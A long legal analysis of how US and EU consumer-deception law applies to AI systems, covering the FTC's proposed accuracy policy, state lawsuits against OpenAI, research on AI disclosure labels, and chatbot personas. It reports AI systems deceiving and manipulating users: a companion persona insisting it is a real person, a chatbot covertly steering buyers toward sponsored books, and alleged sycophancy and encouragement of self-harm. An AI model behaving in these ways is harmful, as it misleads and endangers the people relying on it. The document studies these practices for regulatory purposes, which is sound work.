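The FTC's reasoning starts with marketing by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose slogans and product pages include "Meet your thinking partner", "safe, accurate, and secure" and "truth-seeking AI companion". It concludes that AI companies have promised, in words or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer that current technology and budgets allow. It argues that consumers have come to believe this and now rely on AI for schoolwork, money, health and relationships. On this reasoning, a company that secretly trains its system to put another objective ahead of the user's breaks the implied promise, regardless of what any individual answer contains.

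Suppose a user asks how many people died in two historical massacres. The company has trained the model to understate one figure because it believes historians have neglected the victims of the other massacre. The company's advertisements don't mention massacres, and the user never learns of the training. Under the FTC's theory, the company has still deceived the user, who expected its best attempt at both numbers. The FTC's own example is a developer that trains a model to correct what the developer believes are "historical injustices" in the facts.

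Ordinary errors fall outside the theory. *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), from the marketing news outlet PPC Land, explains that the FTC separates deliberate design choices from hallucinations, the false answers that result from a model's technical limits. This follows from the kind of promise involved, since someone who promises to try their best breaks the promise by trying for something else, but not by failing.

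Treating answers a developer arranged differently from answers the model made up is odd for consumers, because a user who receives a wrong dose for a medicine sees the same number either way. Invented answers are also probably far more common than ideological ones. Evidence that a developer arranged an answer would be in training records and internal instructions, so these cases would depend more on the company's documents than on surveys. The FTC adds that a company's motive for steering is irrelevant, whether it is profit, politics or legal compliance, and Sayyed agrees that this is settled law.

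The test's most contentious application is to compliance with state law. The FTC singles out Colorado, whose revised AI statute, Senate Bill 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The FTC argues that a company that fears liability under such a law for unequal outcomes between racial or other groups may adjust its model's output without disclosing the change. It contends that federal law overrides state law to the extent that the two conflict. Colorado classifies violations of its statute as deceptive trade practices, with penalties of up to $20,000 each. A company could therefore face a deception claim from Colorado if it does not comply, or from the FTC if it complies without disclosing the adjustment.

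A company may pursue other objectives if it tells users so clearly and conspicuously. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, nor would a single notice that later disappears. The notice has to be more prominent the further the system departs from what users expect. Sayyed thinks this concession defeats the argument against Colorado, since a company can adjust its model to satisfy the state and tell its users it has done so.

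### Where the evidence is thin

The FTC's main evidence about consumers is a statistic that they accept AI outputs without further fact-checking over 90 per cent of the time. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, a technology policy think tank's submission, traced the statistic to a March 2026 *Forbes* column with the figure 91 per cent in its headline. The column relied on a report by Anthropic, which found that 8.7 per cent of users checked "facts and claims that matter" in their conversations with its model, Claude. The FTC thus treated a share of one company's users as a share of all consumers' uses of AI. The 8.7 per cent might also leave out users who checked an answer elsewhere, such as in a library or another browser window.

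Even an exact figure for how often people check AI answers would not prove what the FTC needs to show. Szóka and colleagues observe that people may skip checking because they are busy, lazy or not very interested in the answer. Sayyed makes the legal point that the figure may show that people rely on AI answers, but not what they believe about the training objectives. A person who assumes that every chatbot has been tuned to be polite, cautious and legally safe might check just as rarely.

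In *Walters*, the Georgia court thought that a reasonable reader who had seen warnings about errors would be wary, whereas the FTC thinks that consumers are overwhelmingly trusting. The court may have been prescribing how much care a reader ought to take, while the FTC was describing what most people do. The FTC could test its description by asking users what they think developers design AI systems to do, and it can demand companies' own research on the question.

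The slogans are also weak evidence of a promise. Critics regard most of them as puffery. Szóka and colleagues cite a 2020 federal appeals ruling in which PragerU, a conservative media organisation, failed to hold YouTube to its lofty statements about free speech. They also stress that OpenAI's phrase "working hard to make AI systems more useful and reliable" describes an aspiration. This second argument is less convincing, because a stated aim can be false. An English judge remarked in 1885 that a man's state of mind is as much a fact as his digestion, and a company that announces one goal while training for another has misstated a fact about itself. The FTC would find it harder to show that "thinking partner" announces any goal definite enough to be false.

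Slogans also differ between companies. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), a joint submission by those two digital-rights groups and EFF, contrasts xAI's promise of "unfiltered answers" with Anthropic's promise of a safe and secure model. Consumers choose between companies partly because of these promises, so attributing a single promise to the whole industry ignores what each company told them. A case against one company, based on its own advertisements, would avoid this problem.

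The FTC also presumes that the implied promise is material. Sayyed objects that not every implied claim is presumed material, and cites an endnote to the 1983 statement in which the agency said it would take "special caution" with those that are not. Sayyed thinks the FTC might well be able to prove materiality, because people may care whether a system is answering their question or advancing an undisclosed agenda. But they may care less if the agenda affects only a few answers on contested subjects.

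The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026) found that all but one of the FTC's examples were hypothetical. The exception was a conventional case about a company that exaggerated how well its conversational AI could replace human workers. According to Sayyed, the claim that companies are secretly training models to distort facts rests on a single news report about an employee's remarks. The FTC requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for their claims, and it could hold itself to the same standard.

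### What counts as accurate

A deception case compares what people were led to believe with the truth, which here would have to be the answer the system would have given without steering. The three digital-rights groups argue that no such answer exists. Accuracy has a clear meaning for software that reads medical scans, because doctors can confirm the diagnosis, and a vaguer one for software that ranks job applicants. The groups consider it incoherent for a language model as a whole. In the strictest technical sense, an accurate model reproduces the statistical patterns of its training text. To make the model useful, developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and stop at a sensible point, often by asking people which of two replies they prefer. Every step involves a judgment about what a good answer is, so a court has no neutral version of the model to compare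 with the steered one. The law firm ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) likewise objects that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems.

This argument refutes the idea that a model as a whole is accurate or inaccurate, but some individual answers can still be challenged as misleading. The number of people killed in a massacre may be uncertain, but a developer who trains a model to report a figure outside any historian's range has steered it away from the truth, and a judge could examine that. Advice about a marriage or help with a persuasive essay is different, because many replies are defensible. Sayyed would therefore confine the theory to things that can be checked, such as whether a system followed a constraint the company announced, consulted the sources it identified, or avoided data the company promised not to use.

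Bias in decisions about people is the most disputed example. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, from a legal centre that represents low-income consumers, rejects the assumption that removing bias makes a system less accurate. A program that screens job applicants and has learned from managers who seldom hired women may predict those managers' choices very accurately and still be poor at finding good employees. Correcting the bias would bring the program closer to what an employer wants, so it is wrong to call the correction a distortion.

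Sayyed's complaint about selectivity is harder to answer within deception law. The FTC's examples of wrongful steering involve "equity", historical injustice and left-wing ideology, but a footnote exempts refusals to produce legally unprotected content and limits imposed for cybersecurity. Sayyed objects that an undisclosed safety rule diverts a user from her objective just as surely. One defensible distinction is that a user who meets a refusal knows she has not received what she asked for and can go elsewhere, whereas a quietly altered answer looks like any other. But that distinction would exempt all open refusals, whatever their politics, and would not exempt a safety measure that silently made answers worse.

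### The First Amendment

The US Constitution's protection of free speech is the most serious obstacle to the proposal. It leaves the government considerable power over commercial speech, which under the narrow definition only proposes a transaction, but very little over the content of other speech. Szóka and colleagues argue that most AI answers are not commercial speech and that the speaker is the company that developed the system.

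They support this with the FTC's history of restraint. Encyclopaedia publishers promised accuracy and impartiality for a century, and the agency pursued them over their sales methods but never over their articles. In 2004 its chairman, Timothy Muris, declined to act on a petition claiming that Fox News had deceived viewers with the slogan "Fair and Balanced", because nobody could evaluate the complaint without evaluating the news. When the FTC has acted against publishers, it has kept to checkable promises. In 1967 it ruled against Rodale Press for advertising that a health book contained the answer to any health problem. In a 2020 case about a diabetes book, a federal court declined to judge the medical theories inside but let the FTC pursue two advertising claims, that the method had nothing to do with changing one's diet and that scientists had proved it could reverse diabetes in 28 days.

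If an AI system resembles an encyclopaedia, the FTC may examine its advertisements but not its answers. The agency would reply that it is enforcing the claims in the advertisements. Szóka and colleagues answer that it cannot enforce a promise of objectivity without deciding what is objective. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media feeds in which the Supreme Court wrote that the government may not "un-bias" what it thinks biased. The digital-rights groups ask readers to imagine an agency applying the same policy to newspapers and deciding which of them had put ideology ahead of accuracy. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the FTC had already warned Apple in February 2026 that the company's selection of news could deceive users.

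The required disclosure raises a separate problem. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that the government may compel a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, but the government generally may not make anyone profess an opinion. A notice that a model puts ideology ahead of accuracy would be closer to an admission of fault than to a factual disclosure. The digital-rights groups suggest disclosures that would be easier to defend, such as the sources of the training data, results on established tests, or the system prompt, which is the standing instructions a company gives its model before any conversation begins. The prompt already exists, so publishing it would not require a company to describe its own values. In a 2026 study the groups cite, 89 per cent of participants supported some degree of openness about system prompts.

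The First Amendment objection has limits. *Moody* did not decide how the First Amendment applies to AI, and Justice Barrett raised the question in a concurring opinion without settling it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit against Character.AI, declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech. The ACLU (2026) told the FTC that some uses of AI are protected speech or editorial activity and others are not, and the courts will probably reach the same conclusion. An airline's statement about its own fares is clearly commercial speech, and the First Amendment does not protect it if it is false. Szóka and colleagues themselves accept that an AI recommendation shaped by a hidden financial interest may be deceptive.

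Supporters and critics agree more than the tone of the comments suggests. The think tank FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection matter because people use them for financial, legal and medical guidance. Sayyed accepts that AI has no exemption from Section 5, that fine print does not cure a prominent false impression, that hallucinations deserve separate treatment, and that an undisclosed, material gap between what a company says and what it designs can be deceptive. A statement limited to those points would have met much less resistance but added little to what the FTC could already do.

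### The cases against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, relying on existing legal theories. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that the company misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failed to adequately disclose known risks, including reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging users to harm themselves or others. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that OpenAI "claims ChatGPT is safe" while it coaches people towards suicide and pretends to be their friend. OpenAI replied that it has age-specific protections, parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect.

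These are ordinary deception claims, and they avoid several weaknesses of the FTC's proposal. Each state is suing one company over its own statements, and consumers plainly care about safety. Under the omission claim, OpenAI's silence could be deceptive if it knew of a serious risk that users would not expect, even if it had never used the word "safe".

The states still have to say what OpenAI promised with the word "safe". The word is less definite than a claim of 98 per cent accuracy, and hardly any parent would take it to mean that nothing could ever go wrong. A specific claim, such as that the company had tested a safeguard or that a control worked for teenagers, would be much easier to prove false. The states also need evidence of how often the dangerous replies occurred and what OpenAI knew about them. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

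One claim in the states' suits is close to the FTC's theory. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report based on the newsletter Platformer, describes the states' argument that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable in order to win users' trust, and then abused that trust. If the states can prove that the company preferred agreeable answers to correct ones to keep people talking, they will have shown that an undisclosed objective displaced the user's own. That objective is not ideological, and a case based on it would be easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge than one about historical injustice. The FTC's illustrations concern politics, but its principle, applied neutrally, would cover this conduct first.

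Some remedies go well beyond correcting a false impression. Xinhua reports that some of the states want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. A court would struggle to base such a limit on anything the company told its chatbot subscribers. The action is smaller than the states' 2023 litigation against Meta, which involved 42 attorneys general. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) connects the two cases, noting that Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before the states sued OpenAI.

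The FTC is using its existing powers too. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Such an inquiry could produce a record of what particular companies promised and what they knew, which the July proposal lacked, but it may also end without a case.

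### Facts, advice and conversation

Suppose a customer asks the AI assistant on a bank's website whether a particular loan carries a charge for early repayment, and the assistant wrongly answers that it does not. The test applies to this answer as easily as to a false leaflet, because the bank sells the loan, the contract shows that the answer is wrong, and the charge matters to borrowers. It makes no difference that the reply was generated for one person or that nobody at the bank intended it. A general warning that the assistant can make mistakes should not help the bank much, since the assistant is there so that customers can ask instead of reading the contract.

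A customer asks a bank's AI assistant which of the bank's loans is best. The assistant recommends one, and the customer later decides that another would have suited her better. The likely-to-mislead test covers only part of this exchange, because a recommendation is an opinion and several may be reasonable. But if the bank instructed the assistant to favour its most profitable loan while presenting the advice as impartial, the bank has concealed a fact about the advice. A regulator could prove the concealment from the instructions without deciding which loan was best. The same applies if the assistant claims to have compared every loan on the market but has looked only at the bank's own.

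Finally, the customer asks a general-purpose chatbot whether she should borrow money to help her brother, and they discuss it most evenings for a month. The chatbot is warm and encouraging, and she borrows more than she can repay. The chatbot may never have said anything false. Its advice can't be checked against a correct answer, and she may know that she is talking to software. A regulator can check facts outside the conversation, such as whether a lender paid for the encouragement or whether the company advertised the chatbot as a qualified financial adviser. If the regulator finds nothing wrong there, the complaint is about harm, and under American law the question would be whether the chatbot's design was unfair. A finding of unfairness requires a substantial injury, which here is the debt.

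## When a disclosure corrects a misleading impression

Meta could say that it told Thongbue Wongbandue the truth, since it had labelled both the chat and Billie's profile as AI. Companies accused of misleading people often use this defence, and the FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy would let a company steer its model's answers if it tells users clearly enough. The defence works only if the disclosure changes what people believe.

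### What the law expects of a disclosure

A disclosure can correct a misleading impression only if people can notice, read and understand it. In its 1983 statement, the FTC assumed that many reasonable people don't read a whole advertisement, so accurate text may not correct a false headline, and fine print or a routine disclaimer may not correct a misleading claim. A seller can also undo its own disclosure by drawing attention away from it, as Meta arguably did by showing a blue check mark beside Billie's picture.

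The closest precedent for AI personas is the FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015), because it concerns false impressions about who is speaking. It covers advertisements that look like news articles, independent reviews or search results. These can be deceptive even if every statement about the product is true, since people give more weight to a source they think is impartial. The FTC judges a disclosure by whether reasonable consumers recognise the advertisement as an advertisement. Some advertisements need no label because nobody would mistake them for anything else, and the same is presumably true of a chatbot that nobody would mistake for a human.

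The policy draws on decades of cases. In 1967 the FTC considered a newspaper column that described local restaurants in the style of a feature article. It suggested printing "ADVERTISEMENT" beside the column in clear type, but warned that a format may copy a news story so exactly that the caption becomes meaningless. Later it required infomercial producers to announce that the program was a paid advertisement, both at the start and each time they told viewers how to order. It also sued the operators of fake news sites that sold weight-loss pills, although some of those sites had "Advertorial" in small print at the top.

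A disclosure can also come too late. In the 1970s encyclopaedia salespeople got into people's homes by posing as researchers or by claiming to deliver gifts, and the FTC ordered them to show a card stating their purpose before they went in. A seller who makes first contact by deception may violate the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. The FTC applies the same principle online, so a label on the page that opens does not cure a misleading link. A company that advertises an app with "Talk to a real doctor tonight" could therefore break the law even if the app's welcome screen explains that the doctor is software.

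The FTC's guides on endorsements, revised in 2023, define a "clear and conspicuous" disclosure as one that is hard to miss and easy for ordinary people to understand. An online disclosure should be unavoidable. For example, a link marked "How this chat works" is not enough. The disclosure should also use the same channel as the claim, so a spoken claim needs a spoken disclosure.

The UCPD is similar in that an unclear, ambiguous or late notice can count as a misleading omission. Because entering a shop counts as a transactional decision, a lie that brings people to an app may already be a breach, much as in the American cases. The directive is more lenient when the medium limits space or time, because a court must then take account of those limits and of what the trader did to supply the information elsewhere. That helps a company with a ten-second radio advertisement, but a chat window has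 plenty of room to tell users they are not talking to a person.

### A checklist for AI

For AI personas and AI-generated video, these rules suggest checking a disclosure's placement, timing, wording, persistence and fit with the medium. The table's columns cover fit with the medium.

| | Text chat | Voice call | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement | Next to the persona's name and face | In the call itself, not on a website | On the picture, not in the description below it |
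| Timing | Before the first message, and whenever the user asks | In the first sentence | From the first frame |
| Wording | "Computer program, not a person" | The same, in the language of the call, at a pace people can follow | "This customer does not exist", if viewers would believe in him |
| Persistence | Stays on screen as the user scrolls | Repeated in long calls and before any purchase | Lasts as long as the invented person is visible |

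Billie's notice was not persistent, because the first few texts pushed it off the screen. Some legislatures have written parts of this list into law, such as reminders at fixed intervals. Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires that people be told they are dealing with a machine.

Wording is the hardest item to get right, because the disclosure has to contradict the specific belief the persona encourages. The FTC asks for "simple, unequivocal" language, but "AI-powered" could describe a human nurse with good software. Meta replaced its label "Made with AI" with "AI info", which is even less informative, after users complained that the original had wrongly flagged their pictures. On the page for Dr Mia, the health app's invented doctor, the word "AI" might correct the belief that she is human but still leave people thinking that a doctor checks her answers. The company would then need to add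 that no doctor reads the conversation.

A label cannot correct the misleading impression created by a persona that denies being an AI. A user who sees "AI" at the top of the screen and reads "I'm REAL" in the conversation gets two contradictory messages, and the company is still responsible for the false one.

A company can test its label by adding a third group to the copy test described earlier and showing it Dr Mia's page with the label. Suppose 22 per cent of this group still take her for a licensed human. Subtracting the control group's 15 per cent leaves 7 per cent deceived, down from 27 per cent without the label, which would probably defeat an American regulator's case. If 35 per cent still make the mistake, 20 per cent are deceived after the same subtraction, and the label would not satisfy any regulator, even in large type.

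### Noticing, believing, relying, buying

Researchers have run many experiments on AI labels since 2023, and the results look contradictory because the experiments measured different outcomes. People may not notice a label, or may notice it and keep the false belief. Even if they correct the belief, they may still rely on the material, or rely on it less and still buy the product.

Experimenters can get nearly everyone to notice a label by putting it in front of them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, and 94.6 per cent of those participants believed them. In a shop, more things compete with a label for people's attention. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in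 *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book, in most cases with a chatbot's help. They had secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored and, in some groups, told the chatbot to push those books. Afterwards, they scored participants on how accurately they could name the promoted books. The average score was 17.9 per cent without any disclosure, and only 35.1 per cent with a warning at the start and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.

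Studies have found fairly consistent reductions in belief from AI labels. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images, some with labels. The labels reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan found a reduction of 0.27 standard deviations, or about nine points on a 100-point scale, among 877 German Instagram users in 2025. These reductions were modest, and many viewers continued to believe in events that never happened.

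In the American study, the plain label "AI-Generated" reduced belief by only 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for "Manipulated" and 0.34 for a label that mentioned both AI and the risk of being misled. The German study found no difference between "AI-generated" and "Misleading", but the small text under both labels mentioned AI, so the two labels differed little. The belief in question also matters, because consumer law is concerned with the belief that the trader's practice created. A label about how a picture was made does not directly tell people whether its message is true.

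Reliance is harder to correct. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, a fictional local official appeared to admit on video that he had taken a bribe, and participants rated his guilt from −3 to +3. In the second experiment, the average rating was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with a warning that identified the video as a deepfake, and −0.29 in a control group for whom noise covered the incriminating words. The warning thus removed a little over 60 per cent of the video's influence. Across the three experiments, roughly half of the participants who were warned and accepted that the video was fake still used its content to conclude that the person was guilty.

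Clark and Lewandowsky concede that the set-up may explain some of this, because participants judged a fictional man in a fictional scandal and may have treated the video as a clue in the story. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports two further experiments in which a specific warning also only partly reduced a fake accusation's effect, and undermining the witness's credibility did not make the warning work better.

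In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, the labels had no measurable effect on persuasion. The messages moved support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, whoever the supposed author was. This is limited evidence against labels, because the label described the author as an *expert* AI model, which is closer to a recommendation than a caution, and because a reader may reasonably accept a good argument from any source. By contrast, a patient who follows Dr Mia's advice because they believe she is a doctor loses that reason for following it once the title turns out to be false.

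For purchases, the book experiment is the most troubling. When the chatbot openly promoted sponsored books, 61.2 per cent of participants chose one, compared with 22.4 per cent of those who used an ordinary search page. With the warning and labels, the figure was 55.5 per cent. The 5.7-point difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a fall of about 12 points. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw which books were sponsored without realising that this shaped the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also added caveats to unsponsored books or described them flatly, which the label did not reveal. A disclosure that addressed the false belief would have informed users that the chatbot had instructions to steer them away from unsponsored books.

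Labels can also make people trust AI more. Choi, Ghose and colleagues, in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, ran a field experiment with 152,634 users of an Asian car-selling platform, where the average car cost about $62,000. Some users saw a summary of a car's strengths and weaknesses, drawn from its reviews. Adding the label "AI-Generated" raised requests for a dealer appointment from 1,752 to 2,164 and cut purchases from 70 to 38, in groups of about the same size. Their explanation is that people assumed AI had worked through many reviews, and so took both the praise and the criticism more seriously. When the summary listed only strengths, the label made almost no difference to purchases (87 with it, 85 without). The numbers of buyers are small, but the differing results are a reason not to expect AI labels to have a single effect on sales.

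Research on advertisements is mixed. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* describes a field test in which AI advertisements with a disclosure got about 31.5 per cent fewer clicks than unlabelled human-made ones. But EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn’t the problem for most consumers* reports that the research firm MediaScience tested four kinds of label on video advertisements with 900 Americans and found no significant fall in brand choice, memory or liking. The labels ranged from a text in the first three seconds to an icon that stayed throughout. Choosing a brand in a survey is different from clicking on an advertisement, and the second study had so few people per group that it could easily have missed a small effect.

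Deception law does not require a disclosure to reduce sales. If customers understand that Dr Mia is software and subscribe anyway, the label has met the legal requirement. Unchanged sales support a company's claim that her being software was never material only if people noticed and understood the label, so a regulator should ask for all four measurements before accepting that claim.

### Side effects

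A label also affects how people judge the material around it. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 24 news posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Half of the posts made true claims and half made false ones, and each half included both real photographs and AI-generated pictures. Participants correctly rejected a false claim with an AI picture 84.9 per cent of the time when the picture was labelled and 82.1 per cent when it was not. But people who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures and more likely to believe false claims with real photographs. They seem to have taken "AI-generated" to mean "false", and overall they became slightly worse at telling true posts from false ones.

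Pawelczyk and colleagues also found that people who had seen some labels trusted unlabelled images more, by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the size of the labels' direct effect. This rise was clearest for genuine photographs, which people were right to trust, and it was too small to detect reliably for unlabelled AI images. For a shop, though, partial labelling carries a legal risk. If it labels some of its generated coat pictures and forgets others, shoppers have a better reason than before to assume that the unlabelled coats are photographs, and a regulator would find it easier to prove the implied provenance claim. (Duties to mark generated images raise this problem too.)

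Disclosure also puts honest traders at a disadvantage. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people in which disclosing the use of AI lowered trust, even among participants who already suspected it. A competitor who says nothing avoids that loss of trust. Giving a reason may reduce it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which people responded better to a generated news picture when the reason given was protecting someone's privacy rather than saving money, though photographs still earned the organisation more trust than generated pictures did.

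General warnings have the worst side effects. In one of their experiments, Clark and Lewandowsky merely told some participants to be aware that deepfakes exist. This did not make participants more likely to think the video they saw was fake, but it lowered their ratings of the man's guilt, even when the video was real. The researchers recommend avoiding such warnings. The standing notice under many chatbots that AI can make mistakes is the same type of warning. It may make users slightly more doubtful of everything, including correct answers, without helping them find the wrong ones.

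### Knowing it is a machine and responding anyway

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist mainly by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him develop it for months and knew it was a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University found that people rated a computer's performance more kindly when they gave the rating on that computer than on a different one. People in both cases already knew they were using a computer, so they didn't need a label. A modern chatbot, which remembers and flatters, gives people far more to respond to.

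This is awkward for a test based on false beliefs. One way to sort such cases is to ask what fact the user would have to learn for the reaction to stop. Wongbandue needed to learn that Billie was not a woman waiting for him in New York, so he was deceived. A woman who understands that her companion app is software, and grieves when the company closes it, has not been misled, because a better label would tell her nothing new.

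The long-term users who know that a companion is software but think that cancelling would hurt it fall between these two. If the company's design created that belief, deception law still applies, and the general AI label is not a defense. Similarly, some participants knew that the confession was fake and still thought the official guilty. An advertiser who labels the grey-haired man in the sleep-remedy video as AI-generated has disclosed that the man does not exist, but still needs evidence that the remedy works if viewers conclude that it does.

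Deception should require a false belief, because a design can provoke social responses without one, just as films make people cry over characters they know are invented. If deception covered every social response, on the theory that the design fools some part of the mind that a label cannot reach, a judge would have no false belief to compare with the truth and would be deciding how much warmth a product may show.

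In American law the remaining cases would fall under the unfairness test. Suppose the companion app responds to every attempt to cancel with pleading messages, and lonely users go on paying for months. The company will argue that the users knew the character was software and could have avoided the cost by leaving. In a 1980 letter to two senators, the FTC said it mostly uses its unfairness power against sellers who create or exploit an obstacle to free choice, and the pleading could be one. The FTC also said there that emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so it would do better to rely on the money users paid or on damage to their health.

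The EU equivalent is the ban on undue influence, which occurs when a trader exploits a position of power to apply pressure that significantly limits a consumer's ability to make an informed decision. An app that has learned over a year what makes a user stay arguably has such a position. Disclosure plays a smaller part under both rules, and under the American rule it could help the company, since a user who knew what she was talking to had a better chance of leaving.

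## Chatbots that present themselves as people or professionals

An AI persona makes several claims at once, and a label that corrects one of them may leave the others uncorrected. Dr Mia's page suggests that she is a person, that she has a medical licence and that she will put her patients' health first. Big sis Billie told Thongbue Wongbandue that she was real and invited him to New York. A regulator has to apply the likely-to-mislead test to each claim separately, because the answers differ.

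| What the persona conveys | Is it false? | Would reasonable users believe it? | Is it material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am human" | Yes | Often, without a clear notice | Yes |
| "I am a licensed therapist" | Yes, because licences go to people | Some would, including some who know it is software | Yes, as a claim about health |
| "I have feelings for you" | Nobody can show that it is true | Partly, and many users treat it as play | Sometimes, but hard to prove |
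| "I am on your side" | It depends on what the company built the system to do | Probably, above all with a professional persona | Yes, if it affects what users buy or reveal |

### "I am human"

The FTC acted against fake personas long before language models could imitate people. In 2014 it took action against JDI Dating, an English company whose dating sites sent new members messages that seemed to come from people nearby. Members had to pay to reply. The messages came from "Virtual Cupids", profiles the company had generated and marked only with a small letter v inside a C on the profile page. The FTC thought users were unlikely to see this symbol, much less understand it. JDI paid $616,165.

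Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, settled similar charges in 2016. According to the FTC, its staff built "engager" profiles of women, using photographs and details from members who had stopped visiting the site, to get men to buy full memberships. The site's terms had at one time mentioned that some profiles might be fictitious, but few people read such terms. The settlement, which also covered a large data breach, cost the company $1.6 million.

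NGL Labs ran an app that let teenagers receive anonymous messages from friends. In 2024 the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney alleged that the company wrote some of the messages itself, such as "I know what you did", and then charged up to $9.99 a week for a subscription that supposedly revealed the sender. Subscribers got only vague hints. NGL paid $5 million and agreed to stop offering anonymous messaging apps to under-18s. In September 2025 the FTC made similar allegations against another app, Sendit.

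In all of these cases users paid to reach or identify a person who did not exist, so materiality took little argument. The companies had also planned the deception, whereas a language model can produce "I'm REAL" without anyone intending it. The FTC does not have to prove intent, so this difference changes the evidence more than the law. The agency now needs conversation logs instead of a staff manual for writing fake profiles. A companion company has a better defence if its users subscribed knowing that the character was artificial, because they were not misled about that as Ashley Madison's customers were.

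Whether users know they are talking to a chatbot is partly an empirical question. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had 284 people exchange text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who used internet slang, participants picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time, far more often than chance. Without that instruction, they picked it 36 per cent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time.

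These participants knew that one of the two was a machine and were trying to identify it, which is more suspicion than the law requires of anyone. On the other hand, a real product has a name, a welcome page and usually a label, and its users may talk to it for months. The difference between 73 and 36 per cent is the most useful result for a regulator because it came entirely from the persona the researchers wrote, and a company makes the same choice when it writes a character's instructions. GPT-4.5 is well behind today's models, so the experiment probably understates how convincing a persona can now be.

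AI-generated voices are also hard to detect. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found in 2025 that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the person it imitated about 80 per cent of the time, and identified AI voices as AI only about 60 per cent of the time.

In an earlier study by Jones, Bergen and colleagues, people who only read transcripts of conversations were worse at spotting the machine than those who had asked the questions. A copy test that surveys readers of logged conversations, as described above, may therefore find deception in an exchange that the actual user saw through.

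### The European duty to say so

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design it so that they learn they are dealing with AI. This duty applies even if no consumer has been deceived. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Act exempts certain law enforcement systems and interactions whose artificial nature is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person.

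The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, treat that person as the average consumer of EU consumer law. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but national authorities will probably start from them. They ask a provider to work out who is reasonably likely to use the system, whether or not it is aimed at them, and then how informed and careful an average member of that audience is. The expected level of care is lower if the audience includes children, older people or people with disabilities, and can be higher if the audience is purely professional. The provider has to show that it is obvious to people that they are interacting with AI, whereas in an ordinary case about a misleading practice the authority has to prove that people were likely to be misled.

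A robotic voice or visible mechanical parts make it more obvious that a person is interacting with AI, while a human profile picture, natural speech or the ability to hold a personal conversation makes it less obvious. The European Commission wants providers to use the exception only where the average person would have almost no doubt. It also rejects the popular argument that everybody knows about chatbots by now, because people who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one. The judge in the hotel example relied on this argument when he or she expected an observant visitor to guess that Emma was software.

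The passage on vulnerable users is even stricter. If the public can use a system, and the public includes children, older people or others for whom it is less obvious that they are interacting with AI, the provider cannot rely on the exception. By contrast, the UCPD protects a vulnerable group only when several conditions are all met. Read literally, the passage means that the average-consumer standard in Article 50(1) would rarely affect the outcome, since almost any consumer chatbot has some vulnerable users. A provider could fairly object that guidelines cannot narrow an exception that the legislature enacted, and the Court of Justice might agree.

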